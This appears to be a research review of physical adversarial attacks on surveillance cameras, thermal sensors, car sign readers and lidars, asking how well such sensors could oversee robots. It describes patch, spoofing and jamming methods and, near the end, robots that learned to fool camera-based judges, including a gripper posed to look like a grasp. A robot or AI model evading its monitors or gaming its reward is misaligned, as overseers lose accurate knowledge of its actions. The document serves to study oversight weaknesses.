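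Surveillance cameras became a specific target in 2019, when Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé published a patch, printed on a board, that hid people from a person detector. Other groups then put such patterns on clothing. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) treats this as a change in the threat as well as the technique, because a patterned shirt is less conspicuous than a large printed board. Clothing also bends and turns with the wearer, so results with a flat board do not show whether the same idea would work on a moving body.

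Nearly all the surveillance experiments target detectors of people, although a robot's rigid shell might seem easier for an attacker to work with. A detector trained to find pallet robots may have different weak points, so success rates measured on pedestrians are very weak evidence of how easily a robot could fool it.

### What distance and angle do to a patch

Most early papers reported one success rate, often from views close to the one for which the researchers had computed the pattern. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, measured how quickly success falls away from that view. They attached printed patches to seven objects, among them three road signs, a laptop and a book, and photographed each object from about 305 camera positions on average. The target was an image classifier, and an attempt counted as a success if the classifier gave the wrong label that the researchers had chosen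 in advance. Over all the photographs, 45% succeeded. The breakdown varies far more than that average suggests:

| Distance to camera | Nearly face-on (under 15°) | 15° to 45° | Over 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 metre | 63% | 30% | 0.2% |
| 1 to 3 metres | 61% | 49% | 67% |
| Over 3 metres | 25% | 20% | no figure |

Distance has the expected effect, at least beyond 3 metres. The 67% is odd, because a flat pattern should become harder to read as it tilts away. There were only seven objects, so the figure may depend on which of them were in the photographs behind it.

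The same experiment tested a common shortcut, which is to paste a digitally warped copy of a patch into existing pictures instead of photographing a real patch from every side. For close, steeply angled views, this method predicted a success rate of 60%, but the real rate was 0.2%. Its predictions were too high for some views and too low for others, and these errors partly cancelled out in the average, so its overall prediction of 52% was fairly close to the true 45%.

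Yuan and Zhang instead reconstructed each scene in three dimensions from photographs and put the patch into the reconstruction. This method predicted 46% overall and almost nothing for the close, steep views. It was less accurate beyond 3 metres, where it predicted 42% for face-on views, compared with 25% in reality, so simulated results at the distances typical of a ceiling camera are somewhat suspect.

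They then used the method on 59 object scenes and 28 driving scenes, with 2,457 simulated views of each. A difficulty here is that detectors also miss objects with no patch on them, especially from awkward positions. Counting every miss as a success would credit the attack with the detector's ordinary mistakes, so for two of their three tasks they report the difference:

attack gain = failure rate with the patch − failure rate without it.

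As a hypothetical example, if a detector misses a plain sign in 20% of views and a patched sign in 50%, the gain is 30 percentage points. The gain was generally largest near the original view and fell as the camera moved away. In the driving scenes, it often fell faster on one side than the other, because a car passes a roadside sign along a single path. Two detectors given identical views also failed under different conditions, so a patch that works on both from one position may work on only one from the next.

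*AdvScene*'s physical test used a classifier. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports a physical test on detectors, using 30 printed patches under varying light, at 3, 6 and 9 metres and at angles from −90° to 90°. The score was average precision, which combines how many real objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct, so a higher score means a weaker attack. Average precision rose from 60% at close range to 85% at 9 metres. The test used 540 frames, about 18 per patch, which is enough to show the trend but too few to establish how any one patch behaves in a particular position.

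Both results are mildly reassuring for a site with high ceilings, where a camera may hang at or beyond the far end of these ranges and look down at an angle. However, distance matters because it affects how large the pattern appears in the image, and a long lens can make the robot fill more of the picture from the same distance. In the simulated scenes, zooming in raised the pattern's success rate up to a point.

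### Cameras that record heat

Sites that need monitoring at night often add thermal cameras. An ordinary camera records the light that surfaces reflect, while a thermal camera records the infrared radiation they give off, which depends mainly on their temperature. A printed pattern with strong colours may be the same temperature all over, in which case it appears as a plain patch in the thermal image and can't mislead the detection software.

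The reverse is also true, since a pattern of warmer and cooler areas may not show in visible light. Researchers have fooled thermal pedestrian detectors with objects that change the heat pattern, but according to Dela Cruz and colleagues, this became a line of work with its own methods. Success against one kind of camera is therefore weak evidence of success against the other.

Some systems pair visible and infrared cameras. In 2023 Wei, Huang, Sun and Yu demonstrated a single physical patch that worked against both at once. Jiahuan Long's group followed in 2025 with a design meant to work across different detectors and scenes, and in 2026 with clothing whose effect the wearer could switch on. Dela Cruz and colleagues treat these experiments as proof that evading both kinds of camera is feasible. They also point out that researchers have no clear account of which physical properties carry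 over from one kind to the other. Without one, nobody can predict from a successful demonstration whether a different pair of cameras would also fail.

The switchable clothing makes monitoring systems harder to test. An overseer who watches somebody walk past ten times without the system failing may conclude that it works, when the attack was simply off. A test has to include the condition in which the attack is active, and the tester may not know what that condition is.

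How the system combines its two channels also matters. Suppose an attack defeats the visible detector 40% of the time and the thermal one 30% of the time, and the two outcomes are independent. If either detector can raise the alarm, the attack gets through

0.4 × 0.3 = 12%

of the time. If the system waits until both agree, perhaps to cut down on false alarms, the attack gets through

1 − (0.6 × 0.7) = 58%

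of the time. A second camera then makes the system easier to evade than either camera would be alone. The 12% is also optimistic if somebody designs one object to defeat both detectors, since the two failures are then not independent. A published success rate against "visible and infrared" means little unless the paper also gives the rule for combining them.

### When a missed frame becomes a lost track

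Surveillance software normally uses a detector to draw boxes around the objects in each video frame, then passes the boxes to a tracker, which links them from frame to frame and gives each object a path and an identity. Trackers are designed to handle gaps because detectors often miss objects, so failing to detect a robot in one frame of a video recorded at 30 frames a second may not affect the tracking.

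Jia and colleagues explain that a tracker starts a new track only after an object has been detected in *H* frames, and keeps an existing track for *R* frames without a detection. One recommended configuration for 30 frames a second sets *H* to 6 and *R* to 60. An attack that only hides an object from the detector must then hide it for 60 consecutive frames, or two seconds, before the track disappears. Jia and colleagues express this as a success rate of more than 98%, since it is not enough for the detector to miss the object in 59 frames out of 60. No attack published by 2019 came close to that rate.

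Put as a probability, the requirement is even stiffer. If an attack succeeds in each frame with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that it succeeds in *R* particular frames in a row is

*p*ᴿ.

With *R* = 60, an attack that works in 98% of frames has a 30% chance of working in every frame of such a stretch. An attack that works in 90% of frames has a 0.2% chance. But real frames are not independent. A robot hardly moves in a thirtieth of a second, so a pattern that worked in the last frame will probably work in the next, and attacks succeed for long runs of frames more often than the formula implies. The value of *R* matters just as much. Jia and colleagues also tested *R* = 5, because working systems often use smaller values than the recommended one. With *R* = 5, an attack that works in 90% of frames has a 59% chance of working in five given frames in a row.

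Trackers can also be fooled, because they predict where each object will go next and use that prediction to match it to new detections. A false position can make the prediction wrong. In video of road traffic, Jia and colleagues needed to alter only two or three consecutive frames on average to detach an object from its track. With three altered frames, the attack worked nearly every time, while an attack that only suppressed detections worked at most 25% of the time. The researchers tested only 20 clips, hand-picked from 100, and altered recorded video rather than putting anything in front of a camera.

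In *PapMOT* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), people walked past a camera with printed patches, and the tracker gave a person a new identity within 30 frames. As a control, the researchers tested plain white and black boards and an ordinary picture, all the same size as the patch. Tracking stayed steady, so the error was caused by the patch's pattern and not simply by covering part of the body.

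The physical results are demonstrations, with no success rate over repeated trials. Long and colleagues did test the limits of their three patches, which worked from roughly 1 to 4 metres away and generally only when they were within about 15 degrees of facing the camera directly.

Their numerical results come from recorded video and need careful reading. The highest score for overall damage to tracking is 94.6, which looks like a success rate but isn't one. It is the average fall in two standard tracking measures divided by the share of objects under attack:

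score = average fall ÷ share attacked.

Half of the objects were under attack, so 94.6 corresponds to a fall of about 47 percentage points. That is serious damage, but much less than losing 95% of the tracks.

For oversight of a robot fleet, recording the wrong robot can be worse than recording none. If robot 7 enters a closed aisle but the record shows robot 12, nothing on the screen reveals the error. The engineer takes robot 12 off the floor, and robot 7 keeps working. A test that counts only missed detections would score this attack as a complete failure.

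Dela Cruz and colleagues built their review around such problems, sorting attacks by four properties. One is persistence, meaning whether the system under attack judges single frames or builds up evidence over time. The others are the kind of sensor, the physical object that carries the attack, and the operational result. That result may be a hidden object, a phantom object that sets off false alarms, a swapped identity, or evasion of several sensors together. An attack can be strong on one property and weak on the rest. For example, a patch that defeats a visible-light detector in 90% of frames may not work at all against a tracker with a thermal camera.

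They want studies to report how long an effect lasts, whether it holds across sensors, how it changes with the camera and the distance, and whether anyone could plausibly carry the object that produces it. Their review arranges these demands as a ladder of five stages:

1. digital tests on a single model, scored frame by frame
2. physical tests in a laboratory at short range
3. changes of distance and camera
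4. persistence over many frames, including identity
5. visible and thermal sensors together, with attacks that can be switched on

Most papers cover the early stages and far fewer cover all five, although an overseer deciding whether to trust a camera wants results from the last stages. *AdvScene* reaches the third stage for distance and angle in its photographs, but it uses a classifier and no tracker. *PapMOT* reaches the fourth in its demonstrations.

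### False signals in the hardware

Signal injection acts on the sensor's hardware instead of changing the scene in front of it. In most of the studies that Xiao and colleagues compared, researchers assumed that the attacker never touches the target but has studied an identical device beforehand. Xiao and colleagues warn that researchers tend to choose assumptions that help an attack succeed, which can make it look more practical than it is.

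The simplest attack on a camera is to shine a strong light into it. Every image sensor saturates in bright enough light, so the attacker doesn't need to know which model it is. Researchers have done this from more than 10 metres away with portable equipment, though keeping a beam on a small target at that distance usually requires a fixed installation. The attack is also easy to detect, because the resulting image is obviously unusable.

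Producing a false picture is much harder. One route is electromagnetic interference, in which wiring inside a device picks up radio energy as an antenna would. Jiang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Cyber-physical Systems Under Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks*, reviewed more than 80 papers on such attacks and defences for the USENIX Security conference. They write the voltage that reaches the sensor's converter as

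*V*(*t*) = *V*₀(*t*) + *T*(*A*(*t*)),

where *V*₀ is the true signal, *A* the attacker's signal and *T* whatever happens to that signal on the way in. *T* depends on the distance, the angle and the casing of the device, among other things. It is the reason that a result on a laboratory bench may not hold across a room. The attacker can choose *A* but has to live with *T*.

Jiang and colleagues distinguish disrupting attacks, which only have to make the reading wrong, from controlling attacks, which have to produce a particular wrong reading. A controlling attack requires detailed knowledge of the device, often gained by practising on a replica, and control over the timing of the interference. The published attacks on drone cameras disrupt the image, whereas some of those on phone, vehicle and industrial cameras control it. Controlling attacks are the greater worry for oversight, since the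 garbled picture from a disrupting attack can trigger an alarm.

Jiang and colleagues found that most of these experiments took place at very close range or with direct access to the target. Attacks using a nearby electric field worked from at most 7 centimetres away, and those using a magnetic field from at most 15 centimetres. A few attacks using radiated waves worked from more than 6 metres away. Many researchers suggest that a stronger amplifier or a better antenna would extend the range, but Jiang and colleagues call such claims largely unverified. Much of the equipment was bulky, and few experiments used devices small enough to hide near the target.

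Their review also shows that researchers mostly target household devices, partly because a team can buy one and take it apart. They target moving objects less often because it is difficult to deliver a precisely timed signal to something that changes position. An overseer's ceiling camera doesn't move, so it lacks that protection. Passing the usual electromagnetic compatibility tests doesn't guarantee that a device can resist deliberate interference. Those tests check that ordinary equipment can work side by side, and researchers have repeatedly disturbed devices that had to meet such requirements.

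Microphones are among the most thoroughly studied sensors. Ultrasound is too high for people to hear, but a microphone's electronics can turn it into a signal in the audible range. Xiao and colleagues give the longest demonstrated distance for this attack as about 20 metres. They think it is possible without knowing the exact microphone, because so many microphones share the imperfection it exploits. Researchers have also used light to inject signals into microphones from as far as 25 metres away. Both attacks matter for sites that use microphones to detect collisions or receive spoken stop commands, but a command can still fail after it reaches the microphone. For example, replayed speech does not easily get past software that checks who is speaking.

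Motion sensors contain tiny moving parts, and sound at the right pitch can make those parts vibrate as if the device were moving. The longest-range demonstration worked at 7.7 metres. The attacker has to know how the particular sensor resonates, and the amplifier limits how portable the equipment is.

A control system may reduce the effect of the false signal or make it worse. Flight controllers filter out most of the fast vibration that such attacks produce, since it resembles ordinary disturbance. But a gyroscope measures the rate of turning, which the controller adds up over time to get a heading, so a steady error of one degree per second becomes 60 degrees after a minute. Since a robot's motion sensors are usually on board, these attacks matter for oversight mainly where an outsider interferes with a robot, or where an independent tracking tag uses the same kind of sensor.

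A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the timing of faint radio signals, and spoofing means sending it counterfeit ones. Vehicles usually combine satellite positions with lidar and motion sensors, which should protect them against a single false source. Shen and colleagues, whose work Xiao and colleagues discuss, found that a spoofed signal could still take over the combined position estimate when the lidar and motion measurements both became very uncertain, because the estimate then relied mostly on the satellite position.

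A common method of combining two position sensors weights each by the inverse square of its expected error. Suppose, for illustration, that the expected error is 1 metre for the satellite position and 0.1 metres for the lidar position. The satellite position then gets 1/(1 + 100), or about 1%, of the weight, so a false shift of 10 metres in it moves the combined estimate by 10 centimetres. If the lidar's expected error grows to 3 metres, the satellite position gets 90% of the weight and the same false shift moves the estimate by 9 metres. Someone who tested the combination only in good conditions would conclude that it was safe. This matters for delivery robots and drones whose operators follow them on a map, but not for warehouse robots that navigate indoors without satellites.

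The evidence is weakest for radar. Radar spoofing is an old idea, but neither of the two reviews includes it in its tables of attacks. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, mentions radar and satellite spoofing as long-studied problems for which industry has relatively mature countermeasures. That may be right for vehicles, but it gives an overseer no figure for how well radar on a warehouse wall would resist spoofing.

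### What the percentages leave out

A success rate per frame is an average over positions that the experimenters chose. If *w* is the share of photographs in each cell of the *AdvScene* table and *r* the success rate in that cell, then

overall rate = Σ *w* × *r*.

The 45% depends on *w*, and a camera on a site will have a different mix of distances and angles. Suppose it records an object face-on at 1 to 3 metres in 10% of frames, and at moderate angles from beyond 3 metres in the rest. With identical patches, the rate becomes 0.1 × 61% + 0.9 × 20%, or about 24%. For the same reason, readers cannot rank rates of 45% and 70% from two papers unless the cameras were in comparable positions.

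An average failure rate also doesn't show whether the failures were consecutive. If a detector misses an object in 50% of frames over ten seconds of video, it may have missed it in every other frame, and tracking software can easily fill gaps that short. Or it may have missed the object for five seconds straight, which is long enough for the software to lose track of it. Only the second case would be a problem for an overseer.

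The choice of model also favours the attacker, because Yuan and Zhang tested their patches on the same classifier they used to compute them. This is a sensible way to study the effect of distance, but it assumes that the attacker knows the model, which an outsider may not. A site may also replace its detection model without telling anyone, and an attack prepared against the old one may then stop working. But many sites use the same popular detectors, so keeping the model secret is not a dependable protection.

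Few teams repeat another team's physical experiment. Yuan and Zhang note that physical testing across many camera positions is laborious, hard to reproduce and can be unsafe near traffic. Most headline figures therefore come from the people who designed the attack, and researchers have little incentive to write up failed attacks. The benchmark studies help because they measure several attacks in the same way, but they too use a limited set of objects, distances and models.

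Lopez Pellicer and colleagues, who reviewed 237 papers, add that tests on fixed sets of images rarely capture effects on the whole system. An error in perception can grow as planning and control software act on it, or disappear if a later frame corrects it before anything moves. A detector's laboratory score is not enough to predict which will happen, and in a monitored warehouse the outcome also depends on whether the supervisor is paying attention.

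These experiments show that people can fool certain sensors under specific conditions. They don't measure how often monitoring systems fail in daily use, let alone how often robots could fool them. The researchers had time to prepare, could practise on a copy of the system and could start again after a failure. Learning how a robot would do without those advantages would require an experiment in which the robot itself tries to fool the sensors.

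## Measurements on commercial products

Most of the laboratory experiments used vision models that researchers can download and inspect. Commercial camera systems and lidars run software that outsiders can't read, and have extra steps between the detector and what the user sees. Few researchers have tested these products, because they have to buy, borrow or rent them first. Nearly all the public tests concern cars.

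### Road signs and four ordinary cars

Many new cars read road signs through a camera behind the windscreen and show them on the dashboard. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks on four of these cars, all from best-selling US brands and model years 2023 or 2024. They focused on hiding attacks, in which a printed pattern on a real sign makes the software miss it. Nobody outside the manufacturers has the cars' sign-recognition models, so the researchers chose the three attacks that earlier papers had shown to work on models other than the ones used to design them.

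None of the three original teams had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with the teams' advice and tested them on academic models first. Two performed about as well as the originals and the third did better (84.5% against 60.5%), so flaws in the rebuilt attacks probably don't explain the results on commercial products.

The researchers prepared each attack on two academic models, which gave six patterns for each kind of sign. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits, including one car that could read both. Testing six patterns on each of these five functions gave 30 combinations. For each combination, the researchers drove past the sign three times at about 8 km/h, in bright daylight on an empty rooftop car park. The cars read the clean signs correctly in every run.

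In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack never worked. In the other two, it worked in all three runs, and both involved stop signs and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.7%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% on unfamiliar models. The published rates did not reliably predict which attack would succeed. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, and one with a published rate of 18.9% produced one of the two successes.

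Three runs give little information about any single combination. A pattern that works 60% of the time would still fail three times in a row about 6% of the time. But 84 failures in a row across 28 combinations would be unlikely if the typical success rate were near 50%. The 6.7% figure deserves less weight because it depends entirely on one car. Without that car, the rate is zero. For that car's stop-sign function alone, two of six patterns worked, so the average understates how vulnerable that function is.

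Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the US in 2023. This estimate is too high because they added up the sales of five brands to keep the tested cars anonymous, although they had tested only four. Based on their sales figures, four brands would account for between 19% and 30%, and even that assumes that every model of a brand uses the same software.

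### How memory makes hiding harder

The researchers then noticed that some cars kept displaying a sign after it was out of view. They parked each car, placed a sign in view for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars retained the sign in every trial. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation, meaning that the car stores the sign and its location until it has passed that location, however long that takes. An ordinary object tracker typically drops a hidden object within about three seconds.

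With this kind of memory, an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to succeed throughout the approach. An attacker who wants a false sign to appear has to succeed only once. If the approach contains *m* intervals, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and the attack succeeds in interval *i* with probability *fᵢ*, then

hiding succeeds with probability *f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *fₘ*,

appearing succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂) … (1 − *fₘ*).

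The number of intervals is *m* = *d*/(*vt*), where *d* is the distance at which the car can first detect the sign, *v* is the car's speed and *t* is the time it needs to memorise a sign. A car travelling at 30 mph (about 48 km/h) that first detects a sign from 30 metres away and needs half a second to memorise it has four or five intervals.

Suppose the system gets five intervals in which to detect a sign, and a pattern hides the sign 95% of the time in four of them but only 10% of the time in the fifth, where the light is better. The average is 78%, but the chance of hiding the sign from the whole system is only 0.95⁴ × 0.1, or about 8%, because one clear sighting is enough to put the sign on the dashboard. If an attack that hides a sign and one that makes a false sign appear each have a 50% chance of working in every interval, the first succeeds overall 3% of the time and the second 97%.

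Wang and colleagues applied the measure to printed attacks filmed outdoors at up to 30 metres. One attack hid the sign in almost every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Its success rate averaged 57% over the whole approach, but its estimated success rate against a system with memory was 6.6%. For another attack, the same two figures were 87% and 45%. Against models that the attacks had not been designed for, they averaged 39% and 13%.

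The choice of measure can also change which attack looks more successful. One team had published both a hiding attack and an appearing attack. Measured frame by frame, the hiding attack was about three times as successful when the attacker knew the model. When the measure included memory, the appearing attack was more successful, at 88% against 45%.

These system-level figures are estimates. One second is known to be enough for a car to memorise a sign, but the shortest time it needs is unknown, so the researchers averaged over values from 0.05 seconds to one second. They also multiplied the probabilities as if the intervals were independent, which makes hiding look harder than it is. Treating consecutive video frames as independent has the same effect.

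Memory may not be the reason that the attacks failed on the cars, either. The attacks fooled only one car, which had memory, and failed on the only car without it. The cars' detection models may differ from academic ones in ways that stop the patterns from working, and nobody can tell the two explanations apart without seeing inside the product. Wang and colleagues describe memory only as a potential major factor, and their evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

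A later study fits the other half of the prediction, that memory makes false signs easier to produce. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested printed images that people mostly did not take for real signs. Two commercial cars registered the false sign in 97% of runs. The team drove each car away between runs to clear its memory, so one success could not carry over into the next. The high rate can't be credited to memory alone, because the attack design was also new and the researchers had no version of the same cars without memory for comparison.

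### Nine lidars and an assumption that held for one

A lidar builds its view from thousands of distance measurements, known as a point cloud. For several years, researchers studying how to make lidars detect objects that weren't there assumed that an attacker could place false points in any shape, such as the back of a car. The remaining question was whether the detection software would mistake the shape for a real object. Most of the physical evidence came from one lidar model, the Velodyne VLP-16 from 2016.

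In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) tested nine lidars, three first-generation and six newer. On one of them, the VLP-16, improved equipment let them produce over 6,000 false points, compared with about 200 in earlier attempts to create false objects. A car just ahead yields about 2,000 points, so an attacker could imitate one without exploiting a weakness in the detection software. Each point landed within roughly 10 centimetres of its intended position, although the whole shape also jumped by around 35 centimetres from frame to frame.

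The assumption failed on the other eight lidars. The main measurements of false points cover seven of the nine, and for the other two the conclusion is inferred from how they work. The two remaining first-generation units were protected more or less by accident. They fire several beams at once, so one false pulse creates several points at the same distance, and an attacker can't draw a precise shape with points that move together.

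The newer units have features that defend better against false echoes. A false echo produces a point at the intended distance only if it arrives at the right moment after the lidar fires, and an attacker can predict that moment if the lidar fires at regular intervals. Timing randomisation makes the intervals irregular, so the attacker has to guess. A guess that is wrong by 100 nanoseconds shifts the false point by 15 metres. Among the five lidars with this feature, the typical shift ranged from 1.5 to 110 metres.

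Pulse fingerprinting checks where an echo came from. For each measurement, the lidar sends a small group of pulses with a particular spacing and accepts only echoes with the same spacing. A larger group would be harder to guess, but the total light has to stay safe for people's eyes, so each pulse in a group of *N* gets only 1/*N* of the power, and the lidar's range falls to roughly 1/√*N* of its original value. With four pulses, a range of 100 metres becomes 50. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop neighbouring lidars from confusing each other, and Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues found that neither provided complete security.

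### What the two protections stopped

The researchers built a mathematical model from their measurements and applied it to recorded street scenes to test how false points affect detection software. Without protection, five detectors accepted a false car in 80% to 100% of cases. Timing randomisation reduced this to between 16% and 34% on average.

That result depended heavily on the data used to train the detector. One detector accepted the false car only 16% of the time after training on one company's driving data, but every time after training on another dataset, despite the randomisation. The second version could recognise a car from as few as ten points, so it was good at finding cars that are mostly out of view but easy to mislead with a few stray points. The versions that resisted false cars were easier to fool into missing real ones.

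Fingerprinting barely helped against false objects, lowering the attack's success rate by 3% on average. About a hundred false points still matched the fingerprint by chance, which is enough for many detectors to register a car. Fingerprinting was much better at keeping real objects visible, because an attacker who can displace only a hundred points leaves most of a real car's points in place.

Precise timing no longer worked for hiding objects from the newer lidars, so Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues flooded the receiver with false pulses, which scattered the real points to random distances. Timing randomisation can't prevent this because the attack doesn't depend on timing. The attack's average success rate on detectors was still 35% lower for a lidar with timing randomisation than for the VLP-16, and 63% lower for one with fingerprinting.

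The difference between those two lidars was far larger in a driving simulation. When the attack began at least 17 metres from a stationary car, the simulated vehicle with the timing-randomised lidar hit the car in ten runs out of ten. The vehicle with the fingerprinted lidar never hit it at any of the distances tested, even though the attack sometimes fooled its detector. The researchers think its tracker filled the gaps in detection.

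Two of the measurements could mislead a buyer who reads them alone. One newer lidar registered just 28 false points, but the researchers' equipment was poorly matched to that unit, so its real resistance is unknown. A short-range lidar with a reach of 9 metres accepted false points in only 0.1% of the measurements under attack, which made it very hard to draw a false shape on it, but flooding removed 91% of its real points, so an attacker could easily erase a real shape.

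### Tests on a moving car

All of these physical tests involved stationary lidars, and no team had attacked one approaching faster than 5 km/h until Sato, Suzuki and colleagues did so in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (NDSS conference, 2025). They tried to hide a pedestrian from a lidar on the roof of a car, at speeds of up to 60 km/h and distances of up to 110 metres, using a roadside device that followed the car automatically. The tests took place on a private road with a human driver.

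The car's speed made no clear difference. At 60 km/h, the flooding attack hid the pedestrian from a newer lidar in at least 96% of frames until the car was 20 metres away, which is the braking distance at that speed, not counting the distance travelled while the driver reacts. Without an attack, the software detected the pedestrian in every frame between 10 and 40 metres, so the attack almost certainly caused the missed detections.

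The team also developed an adaptive version for lidars with fingerprinting, and here the published success rates need correcting. The detection software often missed the pedestrian with no attack at all. Subtracting those ordinary misses gives the attack gain that Yuan and Zhang used for patches:

| Distance to pedestrian | Missed without attack | Missed under attack at 60 km/h | Difference (percentage points) |
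|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 m | 68% | 27% | −41 |
| 10 to 20 m | 50% | 72% | +22 |
| 20 to 30 m | 51% | 50% | −1 |
| 30 to 40 m | 47% | 87% | +40 |
| 40 to 50 m | 30% | 100% | +70 |
| 50 to 70 m | 0% | 100% | +100 |

The attack clearly works beyond 40 metres. Between 20 and 30 metres, its 50% success rate is no higher than the rate at which the software fails without an attack. The negative figure at the closest range presumably reflects the small number of runs (four at each speed) or some difference between them, since there is no obvious way for an attack to make a pedestrian easier to detect. Even so, a protection that had prevented every simulated collision in the 2023 study no longer looked dependable against an attack designed with it in mind.

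Sato, Suzuki and colleagues also attacked a vehicle that was driving itself. In one test it hit an inflatable car at 5 km/h, and in another it stopped in front of a wall that did not exist. The vehicle used a first-generation lidar and never went faster than 15 km/h. A human drove in the fast tests, so no run combined high speed, a modern lidar and a computer in control.

### Replies and later work

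The traffic-sign researchers informed the makers of all four cars. The road-test researchers informed companies that develop self-driving vehicles, and their paper reports no replies. Neither study mentions a fix.

No independent replication of either set of measurements has turned up. The traffic-sign and lidar studies and the follow-up on false signs all share authors at the University of California, Irvine. Later lidar papers do agree that the generation of the sensor matters. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), which studies attacks on how a vehicle works out its own position, recommends lidars with randomised pulses as an effective defence against false points and says its own attack may be limited against them. But *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) cites earlier research that found none of the built-in protections sufficient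 to prevent serious failures such as missing a pedestrian.

Manufacturers could build stronger fingerprints into the hardware. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) describes a lidar chip that does this. Its designers assume an attacker may know how the defence works but can't predict the random values the lidar generates for each measurement. That is sounder than hoping the attacker doesn't know about the fingerprint, but a chip design is not yet evidence about lidars on sale.

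Researchers disagree somewhat about how easily an overseer would notice flooding. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues expect the random scatter to be easy to detect, whereas *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* describes the false points as statistically indistinguishable from real ones in the point cloud. Both may be right about different tasks. Sorting true points from false ones is hard when each looks plausible, but noticing that noise has replaced a wall should be much easier, and is enough reason to stop the robot.

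### No public tests of the sensors that watch robots

A warehouse would mostly rely on surveillance cameras and safety laser scanners, and no comparable public test of either has turned up. In 2019, a printed patch that hid people from a detector got wide attention in the security trade, with headlines such as SecurityInfoWatch's *Researchers hack AI video analytics with color printout*. The demonstration used one detection set-up, so it provides little evidence of how many of the systems on sale the patch would have fooled.

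The camera adds to the uncertainty. *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks Against Person Detection* argues that earlier patch research neglected how cameras turn a scene into a digital image, which made the attacks unstable and hard to reproduce. Its experiments covered two cameras and four smartphones. This is a better sample than usual, but not a survey of surveillance products with their own detection and alarm software.

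The lidar results are the closest evidence on safety scanners, but they are only loosely comparable. None of the nine lidars was a certified safety scanner. A car's software detects whole shapes and can lose one when its points scatter, whereas a safety scanner stops the machine if anything seems to be inside its zone. Scattered points might therefore cause needless stops more often than missed obstacles, but nobody appears to have published measurements that test this.

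### From a passing car to a shared building

The finding about memory applies most directly, because a site can choose how its monitor handles past detections. If one clear detection of a robot in a closed aisle keeps the alarm on until a person clears it, the robot has to stay hidden for its entire visit. If it has a 90% chance of staying hidden in each of five intervals, it will stay hidden for a whole visit 59% of the time. Its chance of never being seen over 20 visits is then about 1 in 40,000.

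That calculation holds only if the visits differ from one another. The car that missed the altered stop signs missed them in every run, and a camera with a similar blind spot could miss the same robot on the same route for months. More visits would then not raise the chance of detection, and the site would need a camera with a different view or a different detector.

Memory also creates a problem that cars largely avoid. A car can discard a sign once it has passed, but a monitor in a building has no such natural moment to discard a sighting, and it keeps false sightings as well as correct ones. With one check a second and a false alarm in every 10,000 checks, staff would have to clear about nine false alarms a day. How long the monitor keeps a sighting should also depend on what it shows. A sighting of the robot in a closed aisle should persist, but a sighting of it parked safely in its bay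 should expire quickly, or a single false reading could reassure the overseer long after the robot had left.

The lidar attacks all needed a transmitter that a pallet robot does not carry, and the attackers had few chances to learn from a product's responses. In contrast, a robot gets a response every time its monitor halts it. If its developers use records of these halts for further training, the robot could come to favour movements that the monitor fails to detect. The tests on cars did not cover this kind of adaptation, because the printed signs could not change after a failure and no car was exposed to the same sign for months.

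## Experiments with robots trained against camera-based judges

A robot in training, unlike the printed signs in the car tests, changes after each batch of attempts in whatever way raises its score. Several teams have trained robots on scores from people or software judging camera images, and some of the robots learned to look as if they had completed the task when they hadn't.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the best-known case, from joint work with the AI company DeepMind. People watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and chose the clip closer to the goal. Software then worked out a reward function that explained their choices, and the robot trained against it. The method suits tasks that people can easily recognise but struggle to define. One simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour to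 make.

In a grasping task, the robot learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object. A flat image does not record depth, so this pose looked like a real grasp and earned the same approval. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. The camera had worked properly throughout. In the notation for the monitoring chain, two different scenes *x* had produced almost the same signal *s*(*x*), and the lines made the signals differ.

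OpenAI published the case as an illustration and did not report how often the robot did this. The case shows that ordinary training can produce such behaviour, but not how common it is.

### Software as the judge

People are slow and expensive judges, so researchers increasingly use visual reward models, which score a robot's performance from camera images and a written instruction. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 vision-language models (which take in both images and text) on 2,831 recordings of real robots. Each model scored every recording from 1 (no progress) to 5 (task completed). GPT-5 was off by 0.81 points on average and Gemini 3 Pro by 0.85. RoboReward 8B, a small model the researchers trained for the task, was off by 0.67.

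Lee and colleagues then used three judges to train a real robot arm to put a toy monkey on a towel and to open a drawer. With a person as the judge, success rose from 5% to 75% on the monkey task and from 10% to 90% on the drawer task. With RoboReward 8B, it rose to 50% and 80%, and with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model specialised for robotics, to 10% and 45%. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, but the gaps are large. In simulation, they also found a correlation of 0.83 between a judge's accuracy on stored recordings and the robot's success rate after training.

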